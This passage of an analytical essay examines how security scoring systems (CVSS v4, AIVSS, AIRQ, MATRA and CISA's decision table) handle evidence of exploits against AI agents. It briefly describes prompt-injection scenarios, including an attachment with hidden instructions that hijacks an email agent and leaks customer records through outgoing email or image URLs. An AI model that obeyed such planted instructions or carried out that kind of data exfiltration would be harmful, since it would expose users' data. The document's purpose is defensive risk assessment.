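Y is in a higher band than X with the official spacing, but with the other spacing both are medium and X scores higher. The difference between 6.8 and 7.2 could also come from disagreement between raters. If a second rater put two of X's ten factors one step higher, X's sum would be 3.0 and its score 7.2. Experienced people often disagree about CVSS, so two such differences among ten factors would be unsurprising.

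As a simple precaution, the rater can recalculate the score with "partial" set to 0.3 and then to 0.7. For agent Y and this flaw, the results are 6.6 and 7.4, so the rating should be "medium or high". If the flaw had a CVSS score of 8.0 instead, the results would be 8.3 and 8.7, and the rater could report "high" with either spacing.

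## Ceilings and floors that hide new evidence

A ceiling effect occurs when a score is so near its maximum that further evidence can barely raise it, if at all. If half a class gets full marks on an exam, for example, the teacher can't tell from the marks who knows most. Similarly, a rater can grade an exploit correctly and work out a sensible update to an AI risk rating, but the published score may rise by only a tenth of a point or not at all. A floor rule, which stops a score from falling below a set value, can also hide evidence. If an agent's score before the rule is applied is well below the floor, a lot of attack evidence can accumulate before the published score changes.

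CVSS version 4, AIVSS and AIRQ all have this problem, for different reasons. Most of the scores below are new calculations using the publishers' formulas and tables, not figures they published.

### The worst-case default in CVSS version 4

CVSS includes one question about attack evidence, called exploit maturity. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), the official specification, allows four answers.

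| Answer | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Attacked | Someone has reported an attack, successful or not, or a toolkit exists that makes attacks easier |
| Proof of concept | Exploit code is public, but there are no known attacks or toolkits |
| Unreported | There is no known exploit code, attack or toolkit |
| Not defined | The analyst has no reliable information |

The default value, "not defined", gives the same score as "attacked". An analyst who knows nothing about exploitation therefore starts with the highest score the flaw can get. News of a real attack can't raise that score, but it can fall if someone looks for attacks and finds none.

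The size of the fall depends on the flaw. CVSS sorts flaws into groups, each with its own score, and Debian's *constants4.py*, a file from a free CVSS calculator, lists them all. For example, group 000200, which scores 9.3, includes a flaw that lets anyone on the internet gain full control of a system with no account, no user interaction and no effect on other systems. The fifth digit stands for exploit maturity, so the same flaw with only a proof of concept is in group 000210, which scores 8.9, and with no reported exploit it is in 000220, which scores 8.1. The table compares this flaw with a worse one and a milder one.

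| Flaw | Not defined, or attacked | Proof of concept | Unreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone online gains full control of the system and of others connected to it | 10.0 | 9.3 | 9.1 |
| Anyone online gains full control of the system only | 9.3 | 8.9 | 8.1 |
| A user with an ordinary account can corrupt some of the data | 5.3 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

Evidence about exploitation has the least effect on the ratings of the flaws that people worry about most. The worst flaw is rated critical whatever the evidence, while the mildest drops from medium to low once an analyst establishes that nobody has used it.

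The default exists for a good reason. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* explains that a flaw usually gets its score when its CVE number is published. The vendor can't know yet who will exploit the flaw or when, so it publishes a base score for a reasonable worst case, and its customers are supposed to add what they learn later. Attackers might have a working exploit the next day, and rushing to fix a flaw that proves harmless is usually better than fixing a dangerous one too late. Analysts at NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, have similarly scored the worst case when a vendor declined to provide details.

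However, the default is usually wrong. FIRST estimates that only 3% to 5% of CVEs have known exploits. If a company has 100 flaws with default scores, about 95 to 97 are wrongly scored as if attackers were already using them, and the scores don't distinguish these from the other three to five. Many users have complained that base scores are too high. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), threat information was therefore given more effect on the score in version 4, but it can only lower it.

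A company that keeps the answer up to date avoids the ceiling. If it marks the second flaw in the table as "unreported", the score starts at 8.1, then rises to 8.9 when someone publishes exploit code and to 9.3 when attacks begin. FIRST wants people to use the system this way, but it is difficult for AI agents. An analyst needs reliable threat intelligence to choose "unreported", and there is little of it for prompt injection. Most people who rate agents should probably leave the answer undefined, which keeps the score at its ceiling.

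### Threat and mitigation multipliers in AIVSS

The full AIVSS equation, from OWASP, includes a reduction for any defences as well as the uplift for the agent's features:

AIVSS = [C + (10 − C) × (F / 10) × T] × M

C is the flaw's CVSS score and F is the sum of the ten amplification factors, from 0 to 10. T, the threat multiplier, is 0.50 if there is no known exploit, 0.97 if there is a proof of concept and 1.00 if attackers are using the flaw. M, the mitigation factor, is 0.67 for strong defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 1.00 for weak or absent ones. The rater rounds the result to the nearest tenth.

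Evidence about exploits affects the rating only through T, which multiplies the gap between the CVSS score and 10. If that gap is small, the evidence can barely change the rating. The table shows two flaws in an agent with a factor sum of 9 and no mitigations.

| CVSS score | No known exploit | Proof of concept | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.4 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 2.1 | 5.7 | 9.0 | 9.2 |

Going from no known exploit to real attacks adds about 0.27 points to the serious flaw's score before rounding and about 3.56 to the mild one's, roughly 13 times as much. This is hard to justify. A report of real attacks isn't stronger evidence when the flaw is mild, and it doesn't increase the damage the flaw can do. OWASP's own example of a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1 is a slow manipulation that makes an assistant give inaccurate answers. OWASP gives that agent a factor sum of 6.5, so real attacks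 would raise the score from 4.7 to 7.2. With a factor sum of 9, the same flaw would be rated critical once attackers used it, even though it would still result in inaccurate answers.

When a flaw goes from having a proof of concept to being used in real attacks, its score barely changes. T rises by only 0.03, so the score rises by at most 0.3 before rounding, even when the gap and the factor sum are both at their largest. A rater who keeps the default T of 0.97 has already assumed that a working exploit exists, so demonstrating one doesn't raise the score.

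OWASP defends the high default by arguing that, for agents, there is almost no gap between a proof of concept and an attack. A prompt injection is usually plain language that needs no compiling, and attackers increasingly have AI systems that can turn a published description into a working attack. Both points are reasonable about how easily an attack can be copied, but most of the prompt injection chains that Neelou and colleagues found came from laboratories and red teams. That suggests attackers leave many easy attacks unused, or that nobody notices when they use them. Either way, a confirmed attack is new evidence, and a difference of 0.03 is too small to reflect it.

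The 0.50 multiplier has the opposite problem, because a rater can claim it too easily. OWASP requires only that no exploit is known, which is true of any agent nobody has tested. For the flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1, the discount reduces the score from 9.0 to 5.7. Raters should reserve it for flaws that competent people have tried and failed to exploit, with their attempts on record, and use the default for the rest.

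In OWASP's ten worked examples, AIVSS crowds the scores toward the top of the scale. The examples' CVSS scores run from 2.1 to 9.4, and three are critical. Their AIVSS scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, and seven are critical. All ten use the default multiplier. If attackers began exploiting all ten flaws, five of the AIVSS scores would stay the same and the other five would rise by 0.1. One of those five, for an agent with poisoned memory, would move from high to critical because its score would rise from 8.9 to 9.0.

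### Proof that a defence has failed

An exploit can change an AIVSS score much more through the mitigation factor, M. The ceiling doesn't limit this effect, because M multiplies the whole score rather than only the remaining gap. The table again shows the flaw with a CVSS score of 9.4, with a factor sum of 9 and a proof of concept.

| Defences | M | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.67 | 6.6 | Medium |
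| Partial | 0.83 | 8.2 | High |
| Weak or none | 1.00 | 9.9 | Critical |

Suppose a rater scores an agent 6.5, giving it credit for strong defences and knowing of no exploit. A researcher then publishes an attack that bypasses those defences. Changing only the threat multiplier raises the score to 6.6, while also changing the mitigation factor to 1.00 raises it to 9.9. Nearly all of the 3.4-point increase comes from learning that the defences don't work.

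A rater who treats an exploit only as threat information will therefore miss most of its effect. A better first step is to check which defence the attack had to get past and whether the existing score includes credit for it. If there is no credit, the score correctly stays at 9.9, because the rater never believed the agent had a working defence. OWASP sets M at 1.00 by default and asks for evidence before a rater lowers it, so an exploit can raise scores most for agents that had earned some credit.

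Partial failures are harder to score. OWASP defines strong defences as validated and "consistently enforceable under real operating conditions". An attack that succeeds in 60 of 200 tries clearly shows that a defence doesn't meet this definition, but one that succeeds in 3 of 10,000 might not. Choosing 0.83 instead of 0.67 raises the score by 1.6 points, from medium to high. OWASP doesn't give a success rate at which a defence stops being strong, so the rater should choose one before any exploit appears. That threshold could be stricter for an agent that can move money than for one that summarises documents.

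### AIRQ's cap

To avoid the ceiling problem, Adversa AI designed AIRQ to add evidence penalties to each factor's level rather than multiply the score. It says multiplying would make the worst agents indistinguishable at the top, which it calls the "headroom problem".

A penalty can raise a factor by up to two levels, but a factor at level 4 can rise only one level before it reaches the cap of 5. The table shows a factor's level after each penalty.

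| Starting level | Theoretical attack (+0.5) | Laboratory demonstration (+1.0) | Moderate CVE (+1.5) | Real-world incident (+2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

In the bottom row, a laboratory demonstration and a real theft receive the same score. Adversa AI's own illustration of the method has this flaw. It gives the sum for a level 4 factor with a moderate CVE as 4 + 1.5 = 5.0, because the cap removes half a point. The penalties do separate a level 4 factor with a known attack from one without, as Adversa AI intended, but once somebody has demonstrated an attack in a laboratory, no later event can raise that factor's score.

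The weights make the effect on the total smaller still. A penalty p on a factor with weight w adds

(p × w / 5) × 10 = 2 × p × w

to the attack surface score. For the heaviest factor, tool execution, the largest penalty adds 2 × 2.0 × 0.15 = 0.60. If that factor is already at level 4, the cap halves the increase to 0.30. For output processing, the lightest factor, the largest penalty adds 0.28. A documented incident in which attackers took over an agent's tools would therefore move its rating by at most 0.60 on a ten-point scale, and by less if its tools had looked dangerous to begin with.

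### AIRQ's floor, and ChatGPT Agent again

ChatGPT Agent is far from the cap, since none of its factors is above level 2, but its weighted score of 3.80 is below the floor. Adversa AI gives every agent with the lethal trifecta an attack surface score of at least 4.8, because those three features are enough for an attacker to steal data even if the ten factors look moderate on average. This is a fair objection to averaging, but it means that ChatGPT Agent's weighted score can rise by a full point before its published score changes.

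Adversa AI's remarks on four of the agent's factors (user input, external data, tool execution and output processing) cite attacks that researchers have demonstrated. Suppose a rater decides that these attacks on Atlas count after all and adds 1.0 to each of the four factors. Their weights are 12%, 14%, 15% and 7%, which total 48%, so the weighted score rises by 2 × 1.0 × 0.48 = 0.96, to 4.76, but the published score stays at 4.80. The table shows this case and a few others.

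| Evidence added to the profile | Weighted score | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.80 | 4.80 |
| A real-world incident involving tool execution | 4.40 | 4.80 |
| Laboratory demonstrations on the four factors | 4.76 | 4.80 |
| The same four, and one on memory | 4.96 | 4.96 |
| The same five, and a theoretical attack on planning | 5.04 | 5.04 |

The second row is the most worrying because criminals could take over the agent's tools and steal customers' data, and the penalty for that factor wouldn't change the published score. Incidents involving two factors would raise the score only if both were among the three heaviest.

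The last two rows show that the order in which evidence arrives can matter more than its strength. Four demonstrations have no visible effect on the published score, and a fifth adds 0.16. The weakest evidence, a blog post describing an attack that nobody has carried out, then takes the score over 5.0, where Adversa AI's bands change from medium to high.

Nearly every agent in AIRQ has the lethal trifecta, so this case isn't unusual. Any of them with a weighted score below 4.8, whether 2.5 or 4.7, has the same published attack surface score.

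One possible correction is to apply the floor to the starting rating and then add the evidence. ChatGPT Agent would start at 4.80, and the four demonstrations would raise it to 5.76, which is probably too much. The floor already reflects an expectation that someone can combine the three features into an attack, and the demonstrations mostly confirm it. The correction makes more sense for real incidents, which the feature list doesn't predict in the same way.

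### When a ceiling does harm

Sometimes a score should stay the same after an exploit. Consider an agent that reads email from strangers, can send messages anywhere and relies on its own model to ignore hidden instructions. A rater gives it 9.9, and the company keeps it away from confidential data. When a researcher later hijacks it with an email, the score stays at 9.9 and the company changes nothing. The ceiling is harmless here because the rater expected the exploit and the company had already acted on that expectation.

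The same ceiling causes harm when people use the score to set priorities. Suppose a security team has the seven critical flaws from OWASP's examples and can fix one a week. It starts with the orchestration flaw, at 10.0, and plans to fix tool misuse, at 9.9, next. Then attackers begin exploiting a third flaw, in which an agent keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session. Its score was 9.7 when there was only a proof of concept, and it stays at 9.7 during the attacks. If the team works down the list by score, the flaw under attack has to wait. If it follows OWASP's advice and treats all critical scores as equal, it has no reason to prefer any of the seven.

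A ceiling is harmful if an exploit should change how someone who relies on the rating acts, but the number stays the same. The effect can differ between readers of the same rating. A buyer who has already rejected an agent at 9.9 loses nothing, while an administrator who runs that agent needs to know that attacks have started. The same is true of floors. A buyer choosing between ChatGPT Agent and a rival that also has a published 4.80 would want to know if four exploits had been demonstrated against one of them and the other had withstood a serious test.

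### A scale without a top

One remedy is to express the rating in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that a claim is true. The same evidence then adds the same amount whatever the starting rating. In base 10, a likelihood ratio of 20 always adds 1.30.

| Belief before | Log-odds before | Belief after | Log-odds after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −2.00 | 16.8% | −0.69 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 95.2% | 1.30 |
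| 90% | 0.95 | 99.4% | 2.26 |

Evidence that raises a belief from 50% to 95% would raise a belief of 90% to only about 99%, because percentages stop at 100. Log-odds avoid this ceiling because they have no maximum.

Log-odds have two drawbacks. The rater needs a starting probability, which AIRQ and AIVSS scores don't provide. Log-odds also measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the danger. A second, independent report of the same strength would raise the log-odds in the bottom row by another 1.30, but the probability that the agent is exploitable would rise only from 99.4% to 99.97%, which wouldn't justify much spending.

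The top row of the table suggests that the method is better used on questions that are still uncertain. "Someone can exploit this agent" is close to certain for many agents, so more evidence for it can't raise its probability much. "Attackers will use this against our company in the next month" starts from a low probability, and good evidence can make it many times higher. If a rating is stuck at its ceiling, the rater may be estimating something no longer in doubt, and changing the question may help more than changing the scale.

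### Internal scores and evidence labels

A rater can also keep an internal score without caps or floors alongside the published one. This is easy for AIRQ. A level 4 factor would go to 5 after a laboratory demonstration and to 6 after a real incident, so the score would distinguish the two. ChatGPT Agent's internal score would go from 3.80 to 4.76 while its published score stayed at 4.80. Adversa AI already prints the 3.80 in the text of the profile, though readers have to look for it. The internal score still depends on arbitrary spacing between levels, so it is useful for little beyond noticing changes and breaking ties.

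An internal score doesn't help with the other two systems. AIVSS has no cap to remove, because its ceiling comes from multiplying the evidence by the gap between the CVSS score and 10, which shrinks as the CVSS score rises. The flaw with a CVSS score of 9.4 has an unrounded AIVSS score of 9.92 with a proof of concept and 9.94 with real attacks, a difference too small for anyone to act on. In CVSS, a flaw whose exploitation status is unknown gets exactly the same score as one that has been attacked, so an internal score would not distinguish them.

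A separate evidence label works for all three systems. CVSS already has one. FIRST asks people to write CVSS-B next to a score that uses only the base questions and CVSS-BT next to one that also includes threat information, and the full list of answers shows which exploit maturity the analyst chose. "9.3 (CVSS-B)" and "9.3 (CVSS-BT, attacked)" have the same number, but the second is much more urgent. AIRQ has a place for a label in the note that Adversa AI's reviewers write for any agent with an attack surface within 0.3 of 5.0, which includes every agent at the floor. The note never changes the score. It currently covers general security principles but could also list recorded attacks.

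For an AI agent, a useful label would give the strongest evidence so far, its date and the build it applies to, such as "9.7, attacked, confirmed 2 December, default settings". The security team in the example could then sort its flaws by band and then by label, which would put the stolen-credentials flaw first among the seven. The team would still have to decide whether a high-severity flaw under attack should go ahead of a critical one that nobody has exploited, and a rule for this is easier to agree on before the first such case than during it.

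Labels also get lost when people copy only the score into a spreadsheet or dashboard. Raters should put the label in the same field as the score so that the two are copied together.

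## Combining attack evidence with other axes

Many AI ratings combine a score for ease of attack with other scores. AIRQ scores attack surface, blast radius and defence controls separately, then uses a formula to combine them into one composite score. A rater can correctly update the attack surface score after an exploit and still publish a misleading composite, because the formula determines how much the update changes the composite and whether it improves or worsens the agent's rating.

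Ease of attack, damage and quality of defence have no common unit. A rater can measure ease of attack as a success rate or in hours of skilled work, and damage as money lost or customers affected. Defence scores usually reflect which controls are in place, which isn't an amount of risk. Those controls also affect the other two measurements. If an attack succeeds in 60 of 200 tries against an agent with its filters on, the 30% success rate already includes the filters' effect, so a rater who gives the agent extra credit for its filters counts them twice.

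Multiplying a probability by a loss in money gives an expected loss, but AIRQ's axes are point scales. Their units don't determine how to combine them, so the designer has to choose a rule.

### What each rule assumes

Suppose a rater scores two agents from 0 to 10 on ease of attack, damage and weakness of defence, where higher is worse. Agent P gets 9, 1 and 5, and agent Q gets 5 on everything.

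| Rule | Agent P | Agent Q | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 5 | 5 | Neither |
| Product | 45 | 125 | Q |
| Maximum | 9 | 5 | P |

An arithmetic average lets a high score on one axis offset a low score on another, at the same rate all along the scale. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators with a country that scores 6 on all four. Both average 6, though life in the two would be very different. The geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together, allows less offsetting and gives 2.1 for the first country and 6 for the second.

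Multiplying the scores treats each axis as scaling the others. This suits a probability and a loss, since an attack that does no damage carries no risk, however easy it is. It also means that the same exploit raises the score more for a more dangerous agent. One extra point for ease of attack adds 5 to P's product and 25 to Q's.

Taking the maximum, so that only the worst score counts, makes sense for alternative ways into a system, because an attacker can pick the easiest. It makes less sense across different axes, because an agent that anyone can hijack but that can't do any harm would get a terrible rating.

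A decision table avoids the arithmetic. Its designers list every combination of answers and decide what should happen in each. This works only with a few broad categories, because three axes with five levels each would need 125 decisions.

Weights cause a further problem. Many people assume that a 50% weight makes an axis half of the result. Paolo Paruolo, Michaela Saisana and Andrea Saltelli showed in *Ratings and Rankings: Voodoo or Science?* (2013) that it often doesn't. They measure the importance of an axis x to a rating R as

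importance = Var(E[R | x]) / Var(R)

An axis's influence can be measured as the share of the variation in the ratings that would remain if the rater knew only the agents' scores on that axis and used the average rating for each score. Suppose ease of attack and damage each have a 50% weight and are uncorrelated, but the agents' scores have a standard deviation of 1 for ease and 3 for damage. Damage then accounts for 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, of the variation. An axis on which most agents get similar scores has little influence, whatever its official weight. Agents held at AIRQ's floor of 4.80 don't differ on attack surface at all.

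### The AIRQ composite

Adversa AI calculates the composite as

AIRQ score = B × (A × D / 7 + 5) / (A + 5)

A is the attack surface and B is the blast radius, each scored from 1 to 10. D is the total score for five kinds of defence, from 0 to 15. Higher values of A and B mean more danger, but a higher composite score is better.

For ChatGPT Agent, Adversa AI gives an A of 4.80, a B of 4.63 and a D of 9. The calculation is

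4.63 × (4.80 × 9 / 7 + 5) / (4.80 + 5) = 4.63 × 11.17 / 9.80 = 5.28

Readers can easily misread whether a higher score means more risk or less. Adversa AI's guide to the scores describes a composite between 5 and 6 as low risk, but the profile has the word "High" under the 5.28.

The formula is easier to understand in another form:

AIRQ score = B × [w × (D / 7) + (1 − w)], where w = A / (A + 5)

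The bracket is a weighted average of D/7 and 1, and the attack surface sets the weight on D/7, the defence term. A larger attack surface therefore lowers the score if D is below 7, raises it if D is above 7, and has no effect if D is exactly 7.

The table applies these penalties to ChatGPT Agent. In the second row, criminals have used attacks on user input, external data, tool execution and output processing in real incidents, so each of those factors gets the full penalty of 2.0. This raises the attack surface from its weighted score of 3.80 to 5.72.

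| Evidence | A | B | D | Composite | Quadrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published profile | 4.80 | 4.63 | 9 | 5.28 | Tight Operators |
| Real incidents on four factors | 5.72 | 4.63 | 9 | 5.34 | Fortified Leaders |
| The same, and one point less for defence | 5.72 | 4.63 | 8 | 4.98 | Fortified Leaders |
| The same, and three points less for defence | 5.72 | 4.63 | 6 | 4.28 | Exposed Giants |
| No incidents, but a hijacked agent can reach more credentials | 4.80 | 5.00 | 9 | 5.70 | Tight Operators |

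Four real incidents improve ChatGPT Agent's score from 5.28 to 5.34. Few buyers would notice 0.06 points, but they might well notice the new quadrant. AIRQ's four quadrants depend on whether A is at least 5 and whether D is at least 7. ChatGPT Agent would move into Fortified Leaders, which Adversa AI calls "the aspirational quadrant", because attackers had compromised it. Neelou and colleagues write that compromising an agent in this quadrant "requires multiple independent control failures, not a single injection".

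Neelou and colleagues classed 33 of their 100 agents as Tight Operators and 11 as Fortified Leaders, so 44 agents have a D of at least 7. For any of these 44, an exploit that changes only the attack surface will either improve the composite or leave it unchanged.

The last row of the table shows a second reversal, which doesn't depend on defence. The composite score multiplies everything else by blast radius (B), so more potential damage always improves the score. Suppose a researcher finds that a hijacked ChatGPT Agent can read passwords its designers meant to hide from it, and the rater raises credential access by one level. B then rises from 4.63 to 5.00, and the composite improves from 5.28 to 5.70.

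Published scores show the same effect. Adversa AI's *OpenClaw Agent Security Risks* covers a self-hosted agent that runs commands on its owner's computer and takes instructions from many messaging apps. It scores OpenClaw at 8.58 for attack surface, 9.25 for blast radius and 1 out of 15 for defence, all of which count as critical, and gives it a composite of 4.24. Adversa AI's *Claude Agent Security Risks* scores Anthropic's assistant at 4.80 for attack surface, 3.00 for blast radius and 7 for defence, with a composite of 3.00. OpenClaw therefore has the better composite despite having almost no defences. Because Claude's defence score is exactly 7, its composite would stay at 3.00 even if exploits raised its attack surface score to 10.

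### The case for the AIRQ formula

Adversa AI presents the composite as a measure of how much "AI Risk Appetite" an agent supports, or roughly how much capability a company can take on given the agent's defences, rather than as a measure of danger. On this reading, a large attack surface mostly reflects useful features. It is then reasonable to prefer a well-defended agent that reads email and runs code to an equally well-defended one that does neither, and an agent that can't do much deserves a low score even if it is safe.

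That argument works for the starting levels, which describe features, but not for the evidence penalties. An agent doesn't become more useful to its owner because criminals have hijacked it. The attack surface axis combines features that buyers want with evidence of attacks, and above a D of 7 the formula counts both in the agent's favor. Blast radius has the same problem when a researcher finds a power that only an attacker can use.

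A better defence of the formula is that an exploit often shows that a control has failed, so the rater should lower D as well. Lowering D by one point, to 8, is enough to bring the composite down to 4.98, well below where it started. A rater who always lowered D after an exploit would rarely see the reversal.

The published rules require a lower score after a demonstrated exploit only in some cases. Adversa AI caps the score for approval controls at 1 out of 3 if a user can bypass them in a single step, and gives a container only 1 if someone has demonstrated an escape. For input guardrails, however, the scoring levels describe which filters exist, not how well they work. ChatGPT Agent has 2 points for its filters and would still have those filters after a successful prompt injection, so two raters could both follow the rules and disagree about whether to deduct points.

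A modest repair would be to calculate the composite from the attack surface without penalties, and to subtract one point from D for each control that an exploit has defeated, until the vendor shows a fix. One defeated control would then lower ChatGPT Agent's composite from 5.28 to 4.95. The rater would also have to exclude powers available only to attackers from the blast radius used in the composite, and report them separately.

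Even with this repair, the attack surface axis, which holds the attack evidence, would have very little influence on the composite. With D at 9, raising ChatGPT Agent's attack surface from the floor to the maximum of 10 changes the composite by only 0.23, to 5.51, whereas blast radius can change the composite tenfold. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli's warning about weights therefore applies here too.

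### A test for any composite

If one input to a composite risk rating gets worse and the others stay the same, the rating should never improve. Mathematicians call this property monotonicity.

For a formula, the rater can worsen each input by one step in a spreadsheet and look for changes in the wrong direction. With a little calculus, the AIRQ composite's slope with respect to A is

5 × B × (D − 7) / [7 × (A + 5)²]

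Everything in this expression is positive except possibly D − 7, so the composite fails the test whenever D is above 7. AIVSS passes because raising any input never lowers its score. Averages, products, maximums and minimums of non-negative scores also pass, as long as every axis runs in the same direction and no weight is negative.

Favorable new evidence, such as 600 failed attempts by experienced testers, can still improve a rating. The test also does not apply when one discovery changes several inputs and improves some of them. A method that always gave every agent a 5 would pass the test, so a rater should also check that serious evidence can change the rating noticeably.

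### Malicious intent and exposure in agent skills

Raters can also keep the axes separate. In their study of 6,309 agent skills, Pandey and colleagues gave each skill a verdict on whether its author seemed to intend harm and a separate level for how much risk it exposes its user to. Each finding counted towards only one of the two.

| Verdict | Low exposure | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
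| Benign | 3,658 | 1,007 | 745 | 561 |
| Suspicious | 0 | 23 | 75 | 34 |
| Malicious | 0 | 0 | 52 | 154 |

The top two exposure levels contain 1,306 benign skills and 315 that the scanner flagged as suspicious or malicious. No flagged skill has low exposure. A marketplace that checked only for bad intent would miss four-fifths of the most exposed skills. If it checked only exposure, it would treat a legitimate deployment tool the same as one that steals passwords.

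A marketplace should remove a malicious skill, but a powerful and honest one may need only tighter permissions or a warning. A composite score would obscure which response is appropriate and what new evidence changes. If someone catches a skill stealing data, the skill should move down the table to "malicious", but its exposure level need not change.

The verdicts come from applying thresholds to a language model's scores, and when the team rescanned 89 skills, 84% kept the same verdict. Reviewers read 140 randomly chosen skills rated benign in full and found no missed threats. With 95% confidence, this puts the miss rate below about 2.1%, or at most about 125 of the 5,971 skills rated benign. Even if all 125 were in the most exposed group, nearly 1,200 benign skills would remain in it. The company that built the scanner also organised the review, but the gap is large enough that a fair amount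 of error would not close it.

The study also shows how weights can decide a ranking. On the marketplace ClawHub, 65.6% of skills carried some exposure risk and 3.6% showed signs of a malicious threat. On the other marketplace, skillsmp, the figures were 39.0% and 6.6%. A weighted average of these percentages ranks skillsmp as worse only if threats get more than about 90% of the weight. Someone who thought threats twice as important as exposure, and so gave them two-thirds of the weight, would still rank ClawHub as worse because the marketplaces differ much more on exposure. Pandey and colleagues draw no conclusion about which marketplace has better security, partly because they sampled the two differently.

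### Weakest links in MATRA

When axes have to be combined, the structure of the attack can suggest how. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) starts from a harm that would matter to a business, such as the theft of customer records, and lists the objectives an attacker must achieve to cause it. It then lists the possible routes to each objective and rates each route's likelihood as low, moderate or high, based on the attacker's skill and the defences in the way.

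The likelihood of an objective is that of its easiest route, because the attacker can choose. The likelihood of the whole attack is that of its hardest objective, because the attacker needs all of them:

likelihood = minimum over objectives of (maximum over routes)

The rater then multiplies likelihood by impact, counting low as 1, moderate as 2 and high as 3. This gives a risk score from 1 to 9.

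In the team's example, a developer runs a booking website and lets OpenClaw answer customers' emails and query the customer database. A malicious customer hides instructions in an email attachment. To steal other customers' records, the attacker must hijack the agent and then get the data out.

| Set-up | Easiest hijack | Easiest way out | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | High | High | High | 9 |
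| Commands run in a sandbox without network access | High | High | High | 9 |
| The same, with outgoing email restricted and suspicious links removed | High | Low | High | 3 |

The sandbox doesn't help because it restricts only the commands the agent runs. The agent can still email the records, or put them in the web address of an image that the developer's Telegram app loads automatically. The risk falls only when every route for sending the records out is closed.

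This rule passes the monotonicity test and also shows which exploits matter. In the third set-up, another way to hijack the agent doesn't change the risk rating, because hijacking was already easy. An attack that is highly likely to get data past the link filter raises the rating from 3 back to 9. The rule also applies to accidents. The team rates the risk that the agent corrupts the booking records by mistake at 6. A read-only database account lowers that to 3, although the agent is just as likely to make the mistake.

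A rule that rates risk by the easiest route understates it when there are several routes. If three independent routes each work 30% of the time, an attacker who tries all three has a 66% chance of success (1 − 0.7³), but the rule still gives 30%. Taking the minimum across the steps an attack requires can overstate the risk, because two independent steps that each succeed half the time both succeed only a quarter of the time.

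Van hamme and colleagues recognise the first problem and recommend looking at the full attack surface (all feasible routes) as well as the weakest link. However, they calculate numbers only for the weakest link, using likelihoods from expert judgement. A rater with measured success rates could use those instead of the three grades and then calculate the chance that at least one route works.

### CISA's decision table

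The US government now uses a decision table to set deadlines for fixing software flaws. On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which applies to federal agencies and replaces two earlier directives. An agency has to answer four questions about each flaw:

- Can untrusted people reach the affected system over a public network?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV)?
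- Can an attacker reliably automate the attack?
- Does a successful attack give partial or total control?

The table below rearranges the 16 combinations in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* to show the effect of known exploitation.

| Publicly exposed | Automatable | Control gained | Not on the KEV list | On the KEV list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next system upgrade | 14 days |
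| No | No | Total | Next system upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check |

The forensic check is meant to show whether attackers have already broken in, because fixing a flaw rarely removes an intruder. "Next system upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild.

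The table passes the monotonicity test because changing any one answer for the worse never gives the agency more time. The table also avoids the ceiling effect for known exploitation, because a KEV listing makes the requirement stricter in every row. In the bottom row, where the deadline is already three days, a listing adds the forensic check.

The deadlines in CISA's directive depend on which criteria a flaw meets, not just how many, although CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* describes them as depending on the number. Agencies have 14 days to patch a flaw that is on the KEV list and meets no other criterion, but 60 days to patch one that meets two other criteria, being automatable and giving total control. The designers gave evidence of real attacks special importance without having to assign it a weight.

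The table is based on Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a category-based method developed at Carnegie Mellon by Jonathan Spring and other critics of CVSS. Spring, now a senior technical adviser at CISA, helped explain the directive when it came out. An earlier SSVC tree, in CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*, used five inputs to choose among four levels of response, from "Track" to "Act". The new table omits two of those inputs, how much the organisation's mission depends on the system and how an attack would affect public well-being. A vulnerability in a payroll system can therefore get the same deadline as one in a system that displays the canteen menu.

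CISA's main reason for the change is that agencies can't fix everything quickly, and AI is speeding up both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws. CISA cites Verizon figures, quoted in CyberScoop, showing that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the KEV list in 2025, down from 38% the year before. At one large agency that CISA studied, 1% of flaws would fall under a three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* reports that agencies no longer have to use CVSS to set priorities.

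Critics mostly doubt that agencies can meet the table's deadlines. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls them "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV list, expects three-day deadlines to be common and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. His expectation is hard to reconcile with CISA's 1%, which comes from a single agency. Agencies have until about 7 December 2026 to start meeting the deadlines, so there is no record yet to settle the matter.

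*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* also points out that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that attackers are using before CISA has listed them, or flaws that have no patch. These gaps matter for AI ratings because prompt injection rarely has a CVE number or a patch, so it often falls into both.

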